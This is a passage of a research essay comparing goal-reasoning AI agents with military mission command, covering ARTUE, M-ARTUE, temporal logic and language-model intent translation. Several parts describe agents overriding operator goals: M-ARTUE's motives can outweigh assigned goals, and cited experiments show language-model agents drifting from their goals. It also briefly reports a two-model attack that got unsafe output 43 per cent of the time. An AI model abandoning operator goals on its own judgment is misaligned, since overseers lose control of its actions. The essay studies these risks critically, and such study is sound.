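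A planner with a broad enough objective treats every narrower goal as a means, as the battalion commander treats the captain's bridge. This simplifies the question of authority for machines in one respect, because if the operator set the broad objective, the agent needs no further permission to change the goals beneath it, provided it stays within its constraints. But someone then has to write down the broad objective, including how many unidentified vessels are worth one damaged ship. ARTUE's designers avoided that calculation by ranking particular goals by hand.

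Hand-written rules make an agent's behaviour easier to predict, at least in situations the designers anticipated. They help little in other situations, which such agents were built to handle.

### Motives that compete with the operator's goals

Wilson, Molineaux and Aha tried to get around this in 2013 with Motivated ARTUE (M-ARTUE). *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Wilson and Aha, 2021) describes it as using several reward functions to judge candidate goals. It weighs three general motives rather than following a list of correct responses to particular events.

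- The social motive favours goals that the agent's operators or teammates have given it.
- The opportunity motive favours gathering and saving resources, and keeping many actions available for later.
- The exploration motive favours going to states the agent has not been in before.

Each motive has an urgency, which depends on the current situation. Social urgency rises the longer the agent goes without achieving one of the operator's goals. Opportunity becomes more urgent as the agent uses up resources or runs out of options. The urgency of exploring is high at first and then falls. Each goal also has a fitness for each motive, which measures how well the agent's plan for that goal would satisfy it. M-ARTUE multiplies urgency by fitness for each motive, adds up the results, and picks the goal with the highest total:

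score of a goal = Σ (urgency of motive × fitness of the goal for that motive)

Suppose an operator sends a rover to a crater when its battery is getting low. The rover could instead drive to a sunny ridge and recharge, which nobody has told it to do. With invented urgencies of 0.4 for the social motive, 0.9 for opportunity and 0.2 for exploration, the totals might look like this.

| Goal | Social (urgency 0.4) | Opportunity (urgency 0.9) | Exploration (urgency 0.2) | Total |
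|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater, assigned | 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Ridge, not assigned | 0 × 0.4 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.91 |

The rover goes to the ridge, even though the ridge contributes nothing to the social motive. Social urgency rises while the rover keeps the operator waiting. If nothing else changed, the crater would outrank the ridge once that urgency passed 0.67. In practice the rover would probably turn round sooner, because a charged battery makes the opportunity motive less urgent.

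An operator might well approve of this detour, since a rover with a flat battery can't reach the crater. A possible defense of M-ARTUE is that saving resources and learning about the terrain usually help with whatever the operator asks for next. The results give this some support. In a simulated Mars landscape with hazards, M-ARTUE had to get up to three rovers to assigned destinations within a fixed number of actions. It did about as well as ARTUE at three levels of difficulty, without needing rules written for that landscape.

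However, the formula counts the other motives even when they do not serve the operator, and they outweigh his goals if they are urgent enough. A captain who thought this way would weigh her order against resting her soldiers and exploring new terrain. Under mission command, she may consider rest and exploration only so far as they help her achieve what her commander wants.

A narrower weakness of the social motive is that it accounts for the operator's tasks but not his reasons for them. A plan scores high if it achieves an assigned goal and low otherwise. If the captain used M-ARTUE's scoring, blocking the ford would get a low social score because nobody assigned it, and so would a plan unrelated to the mission. She might still go to the ford because of some other motive, but nothing in the score would reflect that blocking it would stop the trucks.

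### Wingmen and squad members

In other projects, the agent works alongside people. Aha describes the tactical battle manager, an agent that flies unmanned aircraft as wingmen for a human pilot in simulated combat at ranges of over 100 kilometres. It receives a mission briefing that covers its own team, the likely opponents, preferred tactics and limits such as a maximum attack speed. It also has weighted "desires", such as staying safe and disrupting enemy movements. Each desire turns sensor readings into a number between 0 and 1 for how well the current situation satisfies it. A goal is a set of preferred values for those numbers.

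A command from the pilot can change the agent's goal. The agent can also change its goal without a command when it achieves the current one, expects to fail, or sees an opportunity such as a better target. These reasons are close to the American triggers for initiative. A better target was the second most frequent cause of a new goal, after a plan that did not go as predicted.

In 200 simulated battles of four aircraft against four, the agent faced a rival program that its makers had designed with the help of former fighter pilots. It won 165 and lost 5. Against a version of itself with every main component simplified, it won 127 and lost 50. The simplified version did far better against the agent than the rival program did, so a good part of the first result probably comes from something other than the components the researchers simplified, perhaps the agent's models of missiles and its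 stock of team tactics.

In these trials, a side won by destroying the other, which is not always what a commander wants from a wingman. If the mission is to protect a transport aircraft, chasing a better target could be a serious mistake, as attacking at the frontier was for François. Fighter pilots who later led one to three of the agents in a simulator said that the agents reduced the workload and helped complete the mission. Their opinions are reassuring about the scenarios they flew, though they gave them after the event.

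*Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot intended to accompany soldiers on reconnaissance and detect when their goals have changed without being told. The Autonomous Squad Member interprets what it overhears, infers what its teammates have probably just done, and matches those actions to a library of known plans.

In the demonstration, three soldiers are investigating a route when one shouts "Man down." The agent considers two explanations, that someone has just been shot or that someone was hurt earlier and the soldier is only now mentioning it. When the same soldier then takes cover behind a tree, the agent correctly recognises that two of the soldiers have stopped investigating the route and are responding to a sniper.

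The robot's goal stayed the same throughout because Gillespie and colleagues had not yet built the part that would change it. They planned to select its goals from its teammates' goals, using criteria from a human expert. They preferred this to letting the robot learn its own criteria because a wrong goal could endanger the squad's mission. Their evidence is one scripted scenario, and they left formal experiments for later.

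Among these systems, the squad member comes closest to reading implicit intent, since it works out goals that nobody has stated. Later designs go further and have the robot retreat when its teammates do, on the assumption that they have seen a threat it has missed. This is often sensible, but a teammate's goal is only evidence of what the squad wants, and frightened soldiers can all make the same mistake. The teammate's rank also matters, because a squad leader who turns back has decided for everyone, while a private may simply have panicked. Gillespie and colleagues do allow for rank in one example. If an ordinary member suddenly has a goal reserved for squad leaders, the robot could infer that something has happened to the leader and inform headquarters.

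In later research, a similar agent estimated the value of different goals from a supervisor's partly stated preferences. It outperformed several simpler methods in simulation. This brings the agent closer to the captain's position, because the supervisor, unlike a fellow soldier, has the authority to decide the squad's purpose.

### The fishing crew

Some of the field's examples involve goals that no superior's purpose would cover. A survey by Vattam, Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, in the workshop collection *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), describes a fishing crew who stop fishing to rescue workers from an oil rig.

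Almost everyone would want the crew to rescue the oil workers, and the example shows why a fixed goal can be bad. But the rescue does not serve the purpose of the voyage. The boat's owner sent the crew out to catch fish, presumably to make money, and the rescue costs him a day's catch. The crew could not arrive at the rescue by reasoning from what the owner was trying to achieve.

The crew's warrant must come instead from their moral duty to save lives and from the law of the sea, which requires a ship's master to help people in danger if he can do so without seriously endangering his own ship. The owner would probably agree if asked, but the crew don't need his agreement and should ignore him if he forbids the rescue.

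An agent that formed the goal of rescuing people because its designers had given rescue the highest priority would therefore be doing something good, but it would not be exercising disciplined initiative. The distinction affects how an operator can limit such agents. He can narrow the captain's choices by stating a narrower purpose, but he cannot restrict the fishing crew that way, because they are not acting on his purpose. If a machine may set aside its mission for some higher duty, people have to decide separately which duties count and who can add others.

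In another paper in the collection, Bobrow, Brinn, Burstein and Laddaga describe a more modest example, an agent they built to drive a simulated car. The agent first encountered ice in the middle of a turn. With its reflective layer switched off, it kept turning the wheel harder and crashed into a building. When the layer was on, it detected that the car was not responding as predicted, suspended the goal of following the route and acted on its safety goals instead. It steered in the direction the car was sliding, braked, missed the turn, stopped safely and worked out a new route. The next time it encountered ice, it drove round it.

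Here the new priority clearly serves the passenger, since a crashed car can't reach its destination. The agent also gave up its original goal only while the danger lasted. Nobody had to infer much about the passenger's wishes, because almost every passenger wants to avoid hitting a building.

### Where the resemblance to mission command comes from

There is little sign that the engineers took the idea for GDA from the military doctrine of mission command, though it closely resembles a captain's initiative. They did work in a naval laboratory with military funding, and they tested their agents on naval and air combat.

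The terms "mission command" and "commander's intent" do not appear in the laboratory's general accounts of the four-step cycle. Gillespie and colleagues do not use either term, although their robot is meant to join an infantry squad, and neither do Wilson and Aha in their later work on underwater vehicles. Aha traces the group's ideas to automated planning, cognitive architectures (computer models of how minds work) and earlier research on software agents. His opening examples are not loyal subordinates either, and include a stormtrooper in a *Star Wars* film who deserts to the other side.

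Aha organizes the agent's activity into a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which he takes from the military thinker John Boyd, though he adds that other frameworks would also work. The design does not use Boyd's idea of a contract between superior and subordinate.

Aha comes closest to commander's intent when he discusses safety. He writes that most such agents follow the operator's commands unless they are in a fully autonomous mode, for instance because they cannot reach the operator. In that mode they may consider other objectives within the operator's intent. This roughly resembles the Bundeswehr's rule for subordinates who can't get a decision in time. Aha also sees a need for agents that sometimes refuse a command. But he treats the central problem as unsolved. He asks how anyone can ensure that changes of goal are consistent with "operator/command intent", and calls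 goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained".

Aha lists "purpose" as one of the ways goals differ, but he means whether a goal is to learn something or to achieve something, not why an operator assigned it.

Comparing the Chesapeake Bay vehicle with the conditions that armies set for a departure from orders shows how far the likeness extends.

| Condition for a subordinate | Nearest equivalent in the underwater vehicle |
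|---|---|
| Trigger | An observation outside the range that the planner expected |
| Purpose | None, because the operator supplies goals without reasons |
| Constraints | A motion controller that steers clear of collisions |
| Neighbours | None, because the vehicle worked alone |
| Report | None in the tests, though the researchers planned to add goals such as informing operators of events |
| Responsibility | None in the software |

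Goal-driven autonomy closely matches mission command in what triggers a new goal, but in little else. The two fields probably arrived at similar answers because they faced the same practical problem. An officer out of radio contact and a vehicle under water both have to cope with failed plans on their own, so both need a way to notice the failure and pick something else to do. The officer also has an agreement with a superior, and the vehicle does not gain one by making decisions in a similar way.

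Other researchers deliberately apply the military ideas to machines. Researchers working on soldier-robot communication for the U.S. Army were already discussing commander's intent in 2017. The most direct recent case is *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), which starts from Australian doctrine and proposes that people should command military robots rather than control them closely. In its version of mission command, the leader states the intent and also sets a risk threshold.

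Hepworth and colleagues ask whether each principle of mission command could apply to a machine. For several, their answer is "Yes and No", depending on what the machine can do and its role among the people around it. In their fictional example, an unmanned ground vehicle takes an unapproved detour that falls within the commander's intent, and the commander then approves it. This is a fairly easy case because a detour changes the route, which is a choice of means, and the commander's later approval would settle most remaining doubts about authority. A vehicle that gave up its destination for a different one would be a better test of the proposal.

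### Research from 2019 to 2026

Goal reasoning has remained mostly a research topic. In 2013 Aha and colleagues wrote that no mature application existed, and five years later Aha could still cite only a few. Some later work has made the agents' choices more orderly. *GRAVITAS* (2019), for example, applies a formal verification method to planning and goal reasoning for underwater vehicles, partly to catch conflicting goals.

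Wilson and Aha set out in 2021 to fix two weaknesses of the Chesapeake Bay agent. It chose one goal at a time without properly estimating the cost, and it did not consider how a detour would affect the rest of the mission. A vehicle that went to inspect a passing ship might later lack the power to finish its survey. In their model, each task has a reward and several costs, including time and risk, and the agent looks for the sequence of goals that earns the most reward without exceeding the limit on any cost.

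Wilson and Aha tried this in a simulation of Boston Harbor, with two underwater vehicles hunting for mines in a one-kilometre square while two surface vessels moved about. The vehicles had four hours and a risk budget of 1,000 points, which they used up by going too close to the surface vessels. Wilson and Aha compared four methods of choosing goals with two simpler agents. One never changed its plan, and the other could find new routes but not change its goals or their order.

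The agent that never changed its plan earned the most reward over five random versions of the mission, but it took far more risk than the budget allowed. Only one of the four goal-choosing methods kept its average risk within the budget, and it earned the second-lowest reward of all six agents. With only five trials, these rankings are tentative. Unlike real vehicles, the simulated ones always knew where the surface vessels were and could talk to each other continuously.

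For the operator, the budget improves on a fixed ranking of goals because he can state how much risk he will accept on this mission, much as Horn wants commanders to include acceptable risk in their intent. If he needs the survey by dawn, he can raise the budget. But three out of four methods failed to keep to the budget, so it is hardly a constraint in the military sense.

The 2021 vehicles could choose only among goals that people had supplied, so they had less freedom than the phrase "goal-driven autonomy" suggests. Surfacing to send the operators a message was one option that the software weighed against the others, whereas a German officer under the 1933 manual had to report a changed mission.

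Wilson and Aha also say that a human operator might change an agent's goals in the middle of a mission because circumstances offer a new goal, or because the current one has become useless or impossible. The American and German manuals let an officer depart from orders on nearly the same grounds. But Wilson and Aha are describing the operator's decision, which they want the agent to make for him when he can't be reached.

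*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (October 2026), which still cites the first ARTUE paper, deals with a more detailed successor to GDA. In the Goal Lifecycle, each goal has its own constraints and passes through stages, from formulation through selection and planning to execution. The agent can repair, postpone or drop a goal along the way. Designers can therefore attach limits to a particular goal, which the original four-step cycle did not provide for.

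*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026) separates an agent's mission from its goals, so that the goals can change while the mission stays the same. A self-driving car has the same mission on a motorway as in a city centre but pursues different goals in each. Some of its goals end, such as reaching a destination, and others always apply, such as keeping everyone safe. The distinction between mission and goals is close to that between purpose and task, and the permanent goals are roughly equivalent to constraints. A designer who adopted it could represent the landing at dawn as the mission, and the survey vehicle would then at least have a chance of identifying the next lane as worth checking.

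## Writing a commander's purpose in a form a machine can check

Typing "landing at dawn" into a field called "mission" would not help the survey vehicle much. Its software needs four things before it can determine that the next lane is worth checking.

- A purpose it can evaluate, such as "landing craft have at least one clear lane to the beach by 0500".
- A ranking of outcomes. The operator has to decide whether a lane cleared at 0530 is worth anything, and whether he would lose the vehicle to get it.
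- Constraints, such as "do not surface within sight of the shore".
- A model that links goals to effects, so that the software can predict that surveying the next lane would help and finishing the blocked one would not.

A better world model cannot make up for a missing purpose or ranking. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* points out that such a model can predict what might happen but not what an agent should do. The vehicle could forecast the result of every possible survey and still have no basis for choosing one over another.

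### What an order leaves for the engineer to fill in

Engineers began attaching purposes to military tasks well before the current interest in AI. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) describes CADET, a program begun in 1996 that expands a sketch of an attack into a schedule of hundreds of tasks. A supporting attack usually can't defeat the enemy in front of it, and its purpose is to help the main attack succeed, so enemy losses are the wrong measure of its success. Ground and colleagues report that including the intent made CADET's tasks fit many more situations.

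They also had to define ordinary words. When officers wanted two attacks to start at the same time, they usually meant that both units should meet the enemy at the same time, not that both should set off together. A human subordinate would probably have guessed this, but the program needed a definition.

*Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, covers what soldiers might mean by a robot that follows their intent. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, roughly from easiest to hardest.

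| Behaviour | Example | What the robot has to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obey a basic command | Go to a waypoint and watch | A list of commands, a route and a map |
| 2. Resolve an ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | Which car, and whose idea of "behind" |
| 3. Meet a condition | Go there without being seen | How terrain and lines of sight affect concealment |
| 4. Work out the tasks | Search an area for threats | What counts as a threat and where to look |
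| 5. Adapt the assignment | Break off to recover a casualty | Which tasks outrank others, the stages of the mission and its end state |
| 6. Work with several people | Handle conflicting requests | Each person's role and whose request comes first |
| 7. Work without regular human input | Choose tasks that serve an end state | The end state, and the risks and rewards of each action |

Holder thinks only the fourth and later behaviours really test a robot's grasp of intent. The captain's move to the ford looks most like the fifth, because she leaves one task for another that nobody assigned. But a robot can put a casualty ahead of a route search because someone has ranked those tasks in advance, and nobody would have ranked a ford that the order never mentioned. To choose the ford, the robot would also have to reason from the end state, as in the seventh behaviour.

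In 2017, Holder did not expect robots to make much use of implicit intent any time soon. People would have to write out whatever mattered as rules, such as always giving priority to casualties. Writing these rules could take so much time that the robot would no longer be worth having.

Soldiers would probably do better to rank outcomes than to prescribe actions. Holder cites a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared statements of intent naming particular courses of action with statements giving priorities on matters such as risk and cost. People who received the priorities agreed more closely about what the commander meant and adapted better.

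### Operationalized Intent

Crews of remotely piloted aircraft share their work with software. On an MQ-9 Reaper, for example, a pilot and a sensor operator supervise an autopilot, a route planner and a program that keeps the sensors on a target. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, argues that researchers had studied what operators want to do but had paid little attention to how they want it done.

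Schneider's framework, Operationalized Intent, describes the "how" in two parts. A hierarchy of quality goals ranks the qualities the operator wants in the work, and a list of execution constraints limits how it can be done. For instance, a pilot might rank staying unseen above saving fuel while following a suspect, and reverse the order on the way home.

In Schneider's study, operators flew simulated missions with disturbances meant to change their priorities, and ranked the quality goals several times along the way. An algorithm then estimated each ranking from mission data. Schneider calls its accuracy "heuristically acceptable", or acceptable by a rule of thumb. The study suggests that software can track an operator's changing priorities, but not that anyone should rely on it yet. Schneider concentrated on the hierarchy and left the constraint list largely unexplored.

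Such a ranking could help the captain choose a method. If it placed avoiding casualties above speed, software could recommend the roadblock over an exposed position at the ford. But the software could not determine that the bridge no longer mattered, because quality goals leave out why the commander wanted the bridge.

### Constraints in the goal lifecycle

The goal lifecycle, which Roberts, Vattam and colleagues set out in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (2014), comes closer to the captain's problem because it lets an agent give up one goal for another. It represents each goal by four items:

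goal node = ⟨constraints, possible ways to achieve the goal, the way currently chosen, stage⟩

A goal moves through six stages: formulated, selected, expanded, committed, dispatched and finished. When an agent first formulates a goal, every way of achieving it is still open. At each later stage the agent rules some out, until one is left to carry out. If the captain's goal is to block the ford, she might first consider mines, a roadblock and fire from the near bank, then drop the mines because she has none.

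Some constraints come from whoever assigned the goal, and the agent adds others as it works. The agent must satisfy hard constraints at all times and should satisfy soft ones if it can. In Roberts and colleagues' example, a vehicle travels between two points in a current that differs from the forecast. It should keep close to a preferred path (a soft constraint) and must stay inside a surrounding box (a hard constraint).

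When the current pushes the vehicle off its path, it can widen its expectations so that the same drift no longer counts as a problem. That may be sensible for a path that is only preferred, but the operator should make sure the vehicle can't change the limits of the box it has to stay inside.

The lifecycle doesn't require a replacement goal to serve the same purpose as the old one. The agent picks the goal it expects to bring the most long-term reward, so its choice depends on the rewards its designers supply. Roberts and colleagues also assume that completing a goal has value in itself for the agent, which isn't true of the captain's bridge.

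Their agent also gives each goal some "inertia", a bias against changing course that depends partly on the resources already committed. This keeps the agent from switching goals too often. In the captain's case, though, it would also make a long night march to the bridge a reason to stay there.

### What temporal logic can guarantee

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In linear temporal logic, one common version, G stands for "always" and F for "eventually". An engineer might write part of the captain's order like this, with ¬ meaning "not":

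G ¬(company on far bank)

F (company holds bridge)

Roberts and colleagues describe a project that uses such formulas to control teams of unmanned vehicles gathering information after a disaster. Software turns a vehicle's goals into a specification, then searches for a controller, treating the search as a game against the environment. If it finds one, the vehicle will behave correctly as long as events stay within the specification.

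The search time grows exponentially with the number of goals about the environment and the sensors. If each extra goal doubled the time, 20 goals would take about 1,000 times as long as 10. Roberts and colleagues therefore use a goal-reasoning program as a "coach", which gives each vehicle few enough goals to keep the search manageable. If no controller can satisfy a specification, the coach gets an error report. This would reveal a contradictory order, such as one to stay off the far bank and also occupy a position there, before anyone moved.

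However, the guarantee covers only the formula. If the bridge were destroyed, a controller that satisfied the two lines above would still send the company there, provided it could "hold" what was left. The engineer could replace the second line with G ¬(enemy trucks in town), which is closer to the commander's purpose, but no controller could guarantee that against an enemy with enough trucks. Constraints mostly concern the company's own behaviour, which it controls, while the purpose concerns the enemy's behaviour, which it can only influence. It therefore makes sense to check constraints with logic and to estimate how well a goal serves the purpose.

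### A formal test for the bridge and the ford

The following test is an illustration, and no army or laboratory uses it in this form. An agent may replace its current goal *g* with a new goal *h* only if all three conditions hold:

1. E[V(*h*)] > E[V(*g*)]
2. *h* breaks no constraint
3. *c* > *t*

V measures how well an outcome serves the purpose, and E[V] is the value the agent expects on average. *c* is the agent's confidence that it has read the purpose correctly, and the operator sets the threshold *t*.

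Suppose an agent is advising the captain, 100 enemy trucks are waiting to cross, and V is the number of trucks her company stops. The threshold is 0.6, which came earlier from weighing the harm of a wrong guess against the harm of waiting. All the numbers are invented.

If the bridge is in ruins, the company will stop no trucks by staying there. By the time it reaches the ford, 20 trucks will have crossed. It has a 75 per cent chance of stopping the other 80 from the near bank, and a 90 per cent chance from the far bank. If the bridge is intact, 60 trucks will try to cross there and 40 will try the ford. The whole company could stop 95 per cent of the trucks at the bridge. If it sent a platoon to the ford, it would stop 80 per cent of the trucks at the bridge and half of those at the ford.

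| Situation | New goal | Trucks stopped by continuing | Trucks stopped by the new goal | Constraints | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge in ruins | Block the ford from the near bank | 0 | 60 | All hold | 0.9 | Go |
| Bridge in ruins | Block the ford from the far bank | 0 | 72 | One broken | 0.9 | Don't go |
| Bridge intact | Also send a platoon to the ford | 57 | 68 | All hold | 0.55 | Ask first |

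The goal of moving to the far bank fails the check because the commander has banned it, even though the company would stop more trucks from there. The goal involving the platoon fails because it is too uncertain whether it fits the commander's purpose. He may want the bridge for his own supply trucks as well as to stop the enemy's.

An agent that passes the test may act only if the operator has also agreed beforehand which goals it may replace. QinetiQ, a British defence company, found that the authority delegated at each level of goal has to be explicit. For example, the battalion commander might let an agent choose between the ford and the roadblock, but not let it give up on cutting off the town.

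Designers can record that authority separately from the goal. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) represents an intent as seven items: goal, constraints, authority, policies, context, success criteria and time. The system never overwrites the original intent and stores each later interpretation as a new version, so an operator could see when an agent had started to interpret its orders differently. If the intent is ambiguous, the system can ask for clarification, fall back on a cautious policy or refer the matter to a person.

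### Where the test fails

The threshold takes no account of how bad a misreading would be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the commander is counting on the ford for his own retreat, and that blocking it would then do as much harm as letting 800 trucks through. Averaged over both readings, blocking the ford is worth

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 800 = −26

so the captain should leave it alone, even though the agent's confidence of 0.9 is well above the threshold. An agent that averaged over the possible readings would avoid this mistake, but only if someone had thought to include the retreat.

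Values that nobody states cause similar trouble. If there are civilians in the mill and V counts only trucks, the agent will give their lives no weight. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 language models on 205 simulated tasks in which users made simple requests but left out something important that the agent could discover by exploring, such as a privacy boundary or the risk of a catastrophe. The best model in these February 2026 tests passed 48.3 per cent. Other language models simulated the surroundings, so some failures may have come from the simulation. People can write down some values in advance, as AI companies do in the rules they publish for their models, but they won't think of every value that matters.

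The number of trucks is also a poor measure of the purpose. The commander wants to keep reinforcements out of the town, but the company could stop every truck and still fail if the enemy's soldiers got out and waded across. An agent that optimized only for the truck count might even let the soldiers pass to save ammunition for the trucks. Counting the soldiers who reach the town would be better, but the company can't see the town from the river. Engineers often settle for a poor measure because the agent can't observe what the operator cares about.

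The test also depends on the agent's model. If the model contains only one bridge and one ford, the agent will calculate its expected values from those two crossings even if the enemy is assembling a floating bridge downstream. The disaster-response vehicles at least alert their coach when something unexpected happens to a vehicle and its controller has no response. When FoolMeTwice, another agent that Roberts and colleagues describe, can't explain what it observes, it invents a model of a new kind of event and uses that model from then on. The new model should help the agent if the enemy builds another floating bridge.

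### Language models as translators

Commanders write in ordinary language, so someone has to turn their words into goals and constraints that a machine can test. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, 2022) collected about 1,000 examples from 230 people playing part of the board game Risk. Each player placed some troops, described the strategy behind the placement, rated six goals and chose up to eight constraints. A small language model trained on these examples identified the goals and constraints from the descriptions better than human interpreters did. It also beat the ChatGPT of the time on 30 examples. But the goals and constraints came from fixed lists, so the study did not test whether the model could recognise a purpose its designers had not thought of.

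In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a military planner in which a language model extracts the higher commander's intent and the stated tasks from an order, then fills gaps in the order by inferring further tasks it implies. They recognise that mistakes at this stage will spoil the plans built on it. The paper does not test the design.

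*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning spacecraft rendezvous, is more cautious. Its language model fills in only what the operator's command explicitly supports and leaves everything else blank, because later stages of planning keep whatever it enters, so an early guess would become part of the mission. If the captain's commander had not said why he wanted the bridge, such a system would leave the reason blank until a person or another program supplied it.

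Other designers use a language model to read instructions but leave the final check to ordinary software. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) tries this in a simulated factory. One agent's goal is to run a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that would draw about 92 per cent of peak load, while another's is to keep the total below 80 per cent from 13:00 to 17:00. A language model converts the sentences stating these goals into a fixed vocabulary, and conventional code checks them for conflicts before anything runs. A similar check could reveal that one army company planned to mine a ford that a neighbouring company meant to cross.

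*U-Define* (2026) likewise uses formal verification to enforce hard constraints and leaves soft preferences to a language model. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) uses temporal logic to fix the order in which a swarm of robots must do things, and a language model to work out the details. The logic produced the correct order every time in the experiments, and letting the language model look up relevant information reduced infeasible plans by 86 per cent.

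These checks work only if the formula matches what the operator meant. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems. They found that the constraints consistently halved the performance of four reasoning models, whether the models wrote plans directly or translated the problem into a formal language for other software to solve.

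In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, to translate instructions into two kinds of temporal logic, and it got 48 per cent wrong. Even when repeated attempts agreed, 37.5 per cent of the translations into one of the logics were wrong. Some instructions may not have a single right translation, since 114 in the test collection had conflicting reference answers.

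Wang and colleagues' solution is to let the software decline to translate. It turns each formula back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original instruction, much as a commander listens to a backbrief. It also checks whether repeated translations agree. It combines the two checks into a score and accepts the formula only if the score passes a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set using translations they already knew to be right or wrong. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) handles doubtful cases by consulting a second language model and then, if needed, the user.

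This threshold limits the average share of all instructions that lead to an accepted but wrong formula, which an operator could easily mistake for the share of accepted formulas that are wrong. With the limit at 10 per cent, the software accepted 34.7 per cent of instructions in one of the logics. If the error rate reached that limit, 10 of every 34.7 accepted formulas would be wrong, or about 29 per cent. For the other logic, the software could not meet the limit without rejecting every instruction.

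The promise also holds only if new instructions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Wang and colleagues tested instructions of a different difficulty, the share of accepted errors rose as high as 15 per cent, above the limit of 10 per cent. A filter for unfamiliar instructions helped in most cases but did not improve the worst one. Orders a commander writes in a hurry after his plan fails may well be unfamiliar in the same way.

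## Whether a machine can take the subordinate's role

Even if software translated every order correctly, the battalion commander would still have to decide whether to send a machine to the bridge on the same terms as the captain. He relies on her competence. They trust each other and share an understanding of the plan, and if she changes her objective, she reports the change and answers for it.

Armies only partly agree on what mission command requires. Hepworth and colleagues compared NATO, Australian, American, British, New Zealand and Canadian doctrine and found 14 principles, none of which appears in all six doctrines. They rated how far machines could meet the six most common principles and compared their ratings with those Robert Bunker published in 2020.

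| Principle | Doctrines that list it | Bunker's answer for machines | Hepworth and colleagues' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | 5 of 6 | No | No |
| Shared understanding | 5 of 6 | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | 5 of 6 | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | 3 of 6 | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | 3 of 6 | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds |
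| Risk acceptance | 3 of 6 | Yes | Yes |

The higher ratings rest on recent advances in AI and on the paper's fictional unmanned vehicle, which drives a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle's abilities are invented, so the last column is better evidence that a machine subordinate is conceivable than that anyone has built one.

### The case for a machine subordinate

A machine that loses contact with its operator has to do something when its plan fails. If it has no authority to change its goal, it carries on with a task the operator would have cancelled, so the restriction doesn't keep him in control. Hepworth and colleagues add that an enemy can attack a constant control link, so a force that delegates decisions to its machines is harder to disrupt.

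In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, Kott and Alberts (2017) expected machines to adjust a plan much faster than people, with less risk of information overload and less reluctance to overturn an earlier decision. People sometimes hesitate to overturn one because they need a superior's approval, or think they do.

Kott and Alberts thought machines would also keep to their stated goals, "with no personal agendas". This would be an advantage over François and the other German officers who exceeded their orders for reasons of their own. But a machine can depart from its goal without being ambitious. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents drifted from their assigned goals under pressure or over long tasks.

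To gain these advantages, commanders would have to be more precise. Kott and Alberts observed that people state their intent vaguely and leave many assumptions unspoken, and predicted that they would find it "difficult and infuriating" to be as formal as machines require. Language models have since made it possible to give a machine an order in ordinary words, which removes much of the frustration, but the orders can still be vague. A language model can fill a gap in an order with a plausible guess that the commander never notices, whereas an older program would have rejected the incomplete order with an error message.

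### The case for an instrument

On the opposing view, a machine is an instrument no matter how freely it chooses. People are responsible for every goal it adopts, because someone wrote its rules or trained it, someone else judged it fit for use, and a commander decided where and when to send it.

If that is right, it makes little sense to excuse a machine's decision as reasonable. Armies excuse a captain's reasonable mistakes partly because officers who fear punishment stop taking initiative, but a machine needs no such encouragement. If investigators excused the machine, they might also never ask whether its makers and commander should have sent it.

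Hepworth and colleagues want to treat robots as active team members, and even to give them the equivalent of a rank. But they also insist that people stay accountable, since a chain of human decisions leads up to every deployment. Their disagreement with those who regard the machine as an instrument is therefore less about blame than about what a person must do beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues think stating a purpose and setting limits can be enough, while those who regard the machine as an instrument will want a person to have approved the new goal, or at least that kind of goal.

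The instrument view seems right about blame, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to decide what the vehicle should do when the bridge is gone. For that decision, it helps to ask which of the captain's qualities a machine can match.

### Competence

A commander judges a captain's competence by watching her on a few exercises and assuming she will behave similarly in war. Richard and colleagues doubt that tests of AI agents support the same kind of assumption. They examined 240 published testing practices, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them that hold less well for such agents.

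One assumption behind testing is that a system stays the same until somebody changes it. An agent that carries memories from one session to the next can behave differently a month after its test, even if nobody has updated the software. Another assumption is that parts that work separately will work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

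Officers also change between exercises, and good officers can make a bad team. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the problems from how the tests work rather than from trials of military agents, so nobody knows how large they are in practice. But a machine's errors are more serious because a captain with poor judgement about fords harms one company, while a model with the same flaw affects every vehicle that runs it. Blumentritt credited German coordination to officers with exactly the same training. Vehicles running identical software would be even more alike, so they could easily predict one another but would also fail together. Richard and colleagues suggest buying from several suppliers for this reason.

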